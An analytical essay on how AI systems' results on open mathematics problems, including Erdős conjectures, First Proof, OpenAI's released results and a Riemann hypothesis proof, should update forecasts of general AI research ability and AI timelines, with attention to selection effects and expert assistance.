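Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. It settled five of the 68 in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The largest number in that set is 8, which is half of 2⁴. Another set of four, 3, 5, 6 and 7, has a slightly smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest could never fall below some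 fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction chosen, some set has a largest number below it.

Success depended more on which conjecture GPT-6 Astra tried than on how many times it tried. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five conjectures it settled, and in none of 172 attempts on 56 of the others. A sixth success on the same conjecture is therefore much less informative than a first success on a new one.

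A score of five out of 68 is little evidence against general research ability. An excellent human mathematician has that ability, but would probably settle none of the conjectures if given three days for each. The failures are also weaker evidence because Bloom made his list after AI had already solved three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance problem, and because a model can fail when mathlib lacks the background material for a proof it has found.

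The successes are stronger evidence because Bloom chose the conjectures before the test and believed a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. They show that a model can do some original mathematics without help, but not whether it can do other kinds of research, since every conjecture came with a precise statement and a way to check the answer.

### First Proof

Another project, First Proof, uses questions that came up in mathematicians' own research. The contributors had already found short proofs but had never published them, so every problem was solvable and no model could have had access to the answer. In February 2026, OpenAI tried all ten first-round problems with an internal model and shared its attempts.

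In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty expert referees graded 39 proofs without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That is a much higher success rate than on the Erdős problems, though it counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it. Adamczewski and Bloom suspect the problems may now be too easy for the best systems.

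These problems resemble everyday research more closely than famous conjectures do, but they leave out an important part of it, which is finding what to prove. Daniel Litt says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. He describes his research as looking for the most basic situation that mathematicians do not understand. In First Proof, the contributors had found the statements before the AI systems started. People on both sides should therefore expect a system that is very good at proving things to score well, whether or not it can also find the right things to prove.

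### OpenAI's selected results

OpenAI described the ten results it released in August as "a selection". It chose problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years, and said that each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

In October OpenAI released 372 more results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which counts substantial progress on a problem as well as full solutions. After taking advice from an independent group of mathematicians, OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and statistics on how many problems the model attempted, as listed in its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An average result took about as much computing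 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

The announcement itself gives no success rate. If the model had tried 1,000 problems, 372 results would mean that it succeeded 37% of the time. If it had tried 20,000, the rate would be less than 2%. Either rate would be very useful to mathematicians, because attempts are cheap to run. But a 37% rate would suggest that the model can solve most kinds of problem people give it, while a rate below 2% would suggest that it does well on an unusual few.

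The 372 results are also much weaker evidence than 372 separate results would be, because they all come from one model. Once people know that the model is very good at this kind of problem, they should expect many such results, and the 300th adds almost no evidence. If each result were only 1.1 times as likely with general ability as without it, counting them separately would multiply the odds of general ability by more than 10¹⁵, which would make even a firm sceptic almost certain.

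### A problem named in advance

Yudkowsky has a good answer to people who think companies are just reporting their successes. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, he says that for thirty years, the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He accepts that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

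This makes the Riemann proof more like the single named problem in the worked example than like one of 20. But a proof of another Millennium Prize problem would also have drawn a lot of attention, and in September OpenAI proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations. Six of the prize problems were open at the start of the year. If a proof of any of them would have had the same effect on people, the invented chances become 62% and 26%, and the estimate rises from 30% to 50% instead of 56%, so selection weakens this evidence only a little.

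But a system without general ability might still solve a problem that was named in advance. Marcus expected AI to do especially well in mathematics because machines can check proofs. Someone who agrees with him might give AI a 12% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis without general ability and a 15% chance with it. A proof would raise their estimate that AI has general ability from 30% to only 35%.

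The proof surprised nearly everyone, but surprise alone is not evidence of general ability either. If the chances in the example were 0.3% and 0.1% instead of 15% and 5%, the ratio would still be 3 and the new estimate would still be 56%. A very surprising proof shows that people had underestimated AI at mathematics. It favors general ability only if people who believed in general ability had more reason to expect the proof than those who didn't.

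Yudkowsky's conclusion is mainly about work that people can definitely test. The Riemann proof is better evidence for that conclusion than for general research ability, because general research includes more kinds of work.

### How an expert's help changes the estimate

In December 2026 Google DeepMind and the mathematician Carlo Pagano released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. In a system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further.

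An imaginary quadratic field is a number system made by adding the square root of a negative number to the rational numbers. Each one has a class group, a finite group that measures how badly unique factorization fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that, for any odd prime ℓ, these groups have on average 2 elements whose ℓth power is the identity. For ℓ = 5, the number of such elements in each group is a power of 5, such as 1, 5 or 25. The average would be 2 if, for instance, three-quarters of the fields had one such element and the rest had five.

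Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971. Before the new proof, mathematicians could not show that the average for ℓ = 5 stays below some fixed limit. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains that the best previous result, from 2000, allowed the average to grow roughly like the fourth root of the size of the fields, which permits an average of about 1,000 for fields up to size 10¹². The new proof shows that the average is exactly 2.

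Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University, was the only human collaborator. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers attribute the arguments to Cogentic, DeepMind's system of cooperating agents. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems.

An expert's guidance makes success more likely whether or not the system has general ability, but it should help most where the system's own judgment is weak. Suppose that guidance raises the chance of a proof from 15% to 20% with general ability and from 5% to 10% without it. The ratio of the two chances falls from 3 to 2, so a proof raises the estimated probability of general ability from 30% to 46% instead of 56%. If the expert made every decision that required research judgment, the two chances could be equal, and the proof would not change the estimate.

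How much to discount the Cohen–Lenstra proof therefore depends on what Pagano told the agents. Suggesting the main idea would justify a larger discount than suggesting only the problem. Forecasters should probably discount the Riemann proof more, because Alpöge chose the route that led to it. They have no reason to discount the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, which a model found without human input.

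Pagano's involvement also does not show that the agents needed him. A week earlier, Google had released six papers by Cogentic. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people contributed only the initial prompt. One of the papers gives a method for breaking large numbers into primes that improves on the best proven result since 1992. The six papers are better evidence of what the system can do alone, although Google may have chosen them from a larger set of attempts.

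The discount applies only to forecasts about AI working alone. Anyone forecasting how quickly mathematicians using AI will settle open conjectures can give the Cohen–Lenstra proof full weight.

### Forecasts of the Riemann proof

Just before Alpöge's announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035. In July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users rarely update their predictions, so their actual expectations were probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

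Claude did even worse. When asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days, it said 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. A constant daily chance that gave a 50% chance of a proof by 2035 would have meant nearly 1% for any 40 days. Claude later decided that its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence. People rarely ask whether someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis in the next 40 days, so the question was a clue that someone might already have done it.

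The proof had a large effect on forecasts about other mathematics. In about a week, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028, as implied by a real-money prediction market, rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low. It was reasonable to revise this forecast because of a mathematical proof, since the forecast was also about mathematics.

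### Forecasts of AI in general

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, made a much broader change on November 10. Its most important milestone is an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all consider it likely in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

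The Riemann proof could not have caused this change, because it came ten days later. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even the most optimistic version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, so the model needed a major correction if METR was right. But METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the lower end of that range would require a much smaller correction.

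The group's earlier forecast changes were not based on proofs either. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts for automated programming more than a year earlier, mainly because AI agents had become better at long programming tasks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier, after the group looked at how much AI speeds up programmers and how much AI companies earn.

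Patel relied more on mathematics. He writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and he now expects it by 2030. He calls the progress in mathematics "a really important update", though he too wrote before the Riemann announcement. His other evidence comes directly from AI companies, including METR's assessment and OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

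If Patel is wrong that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best, the proofs should change his forecast much less, but the evidence from the companies would be just as strong. That mistake would affect the AI Futures Project's forecast less because its main evidence is about AI research.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel a week after the Riemann announcement that his median date for full automation was 2040, which is much later. He still thinks AI is improving quickly. By the end of 2027, he expects it to beat any game on the video game store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

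Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens after AI starts doing AI research. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will probably use the same computing power so much more efficiently that each improvement makes the next one faster. Erdil puts the chance of such a feedback loop in the next three years at 10% to 20%, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify more. Proofs of famous conjectures do little to settle this, since a model can prove a theorem without showing that it can make AI research less dependent on large experiments. Erdil would have more reason to change his forecast if AI progress kept accelerating at a company whose computing power had stopped growing.
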